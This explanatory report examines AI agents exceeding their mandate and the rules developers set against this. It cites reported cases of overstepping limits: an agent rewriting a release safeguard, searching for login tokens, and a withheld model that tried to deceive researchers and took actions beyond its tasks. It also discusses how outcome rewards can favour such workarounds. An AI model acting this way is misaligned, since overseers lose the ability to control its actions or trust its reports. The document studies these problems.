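Users often benefit from work they didn't explicitly request. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had finished. The tests the agents had added caught 68 percent of the bugs overall and 23 percent of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. A reasonable user who asks for a bug fix would probably accept a new test with it, so the test may fall within the mandate even though it makes the change larger.

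Asking too often also causes problems. At the low rate of serious actions that OpenAI measured for Sol, requiring one confirmation per task would interrupt users about 740 times for each serious action. Users might still miss that action, since they tend to approve most requests. Unneeded questions also annoyed some users of Wu and colleagues' model. It makes more sense to require confirmation only for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse.

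Unrequested action also differs from pursuing a goal the user doesn't share. An overeager agent will often stop if someone states the limit clearly, as two of the three models in Lim and Neo's test did. A scheming model might instead hide what it did.

The distinction is less reassuring when an agent works around safeguards to finish a task. Searching for login tokens or rewriting a release check would also be useful to a model with harmful goals. If training rewards these methods, it could make such a model more dangerous, even without creating the harmful goals.

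### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells agents to stay within the agreed scope and ask before widening it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within what they have been asked and authorized to do. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without constant interruptions, such as making its choices easy to reverse. But it should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for approval is most likely to be worthwhile.

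Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and tells models to fail a task rather than work around a rule. It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should report that it can't do a task as specified rather than subvert a safeguard.

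All three documents would have required Sol to stop when it couldn't find the virtual machines it had permission to delete. Microsoft's rule is clearest when an agent meets an explicit barrier, such as the release safeguard that GPT-6 Astra rewrote. It is less helpful when a request is vague and no rule applies, as with Anna's two phone numbers, because the agent still has to judge what the user meant and whether to ask.

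The rule could also conflict with an outcome reward, which gives nothing to an agent that stops and admits failure but full credit to one that gets around the barrier unnoticed. To teach Microsoft's rule through reinforcement learning, developers would have to reward justified failure or penalize the workaround. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

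### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Concerns about the model's conduct reportedly included overreach. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the shortfall was in alignment tests.

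OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

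The decision shows that a developer can treat such conduct as a reason to hold back a more capable model, even at a commercial cost. But OpenAI has not published the test results, and the reports describe deception as well as trouble staying within authorized tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the overreach alone would have stopped the release.
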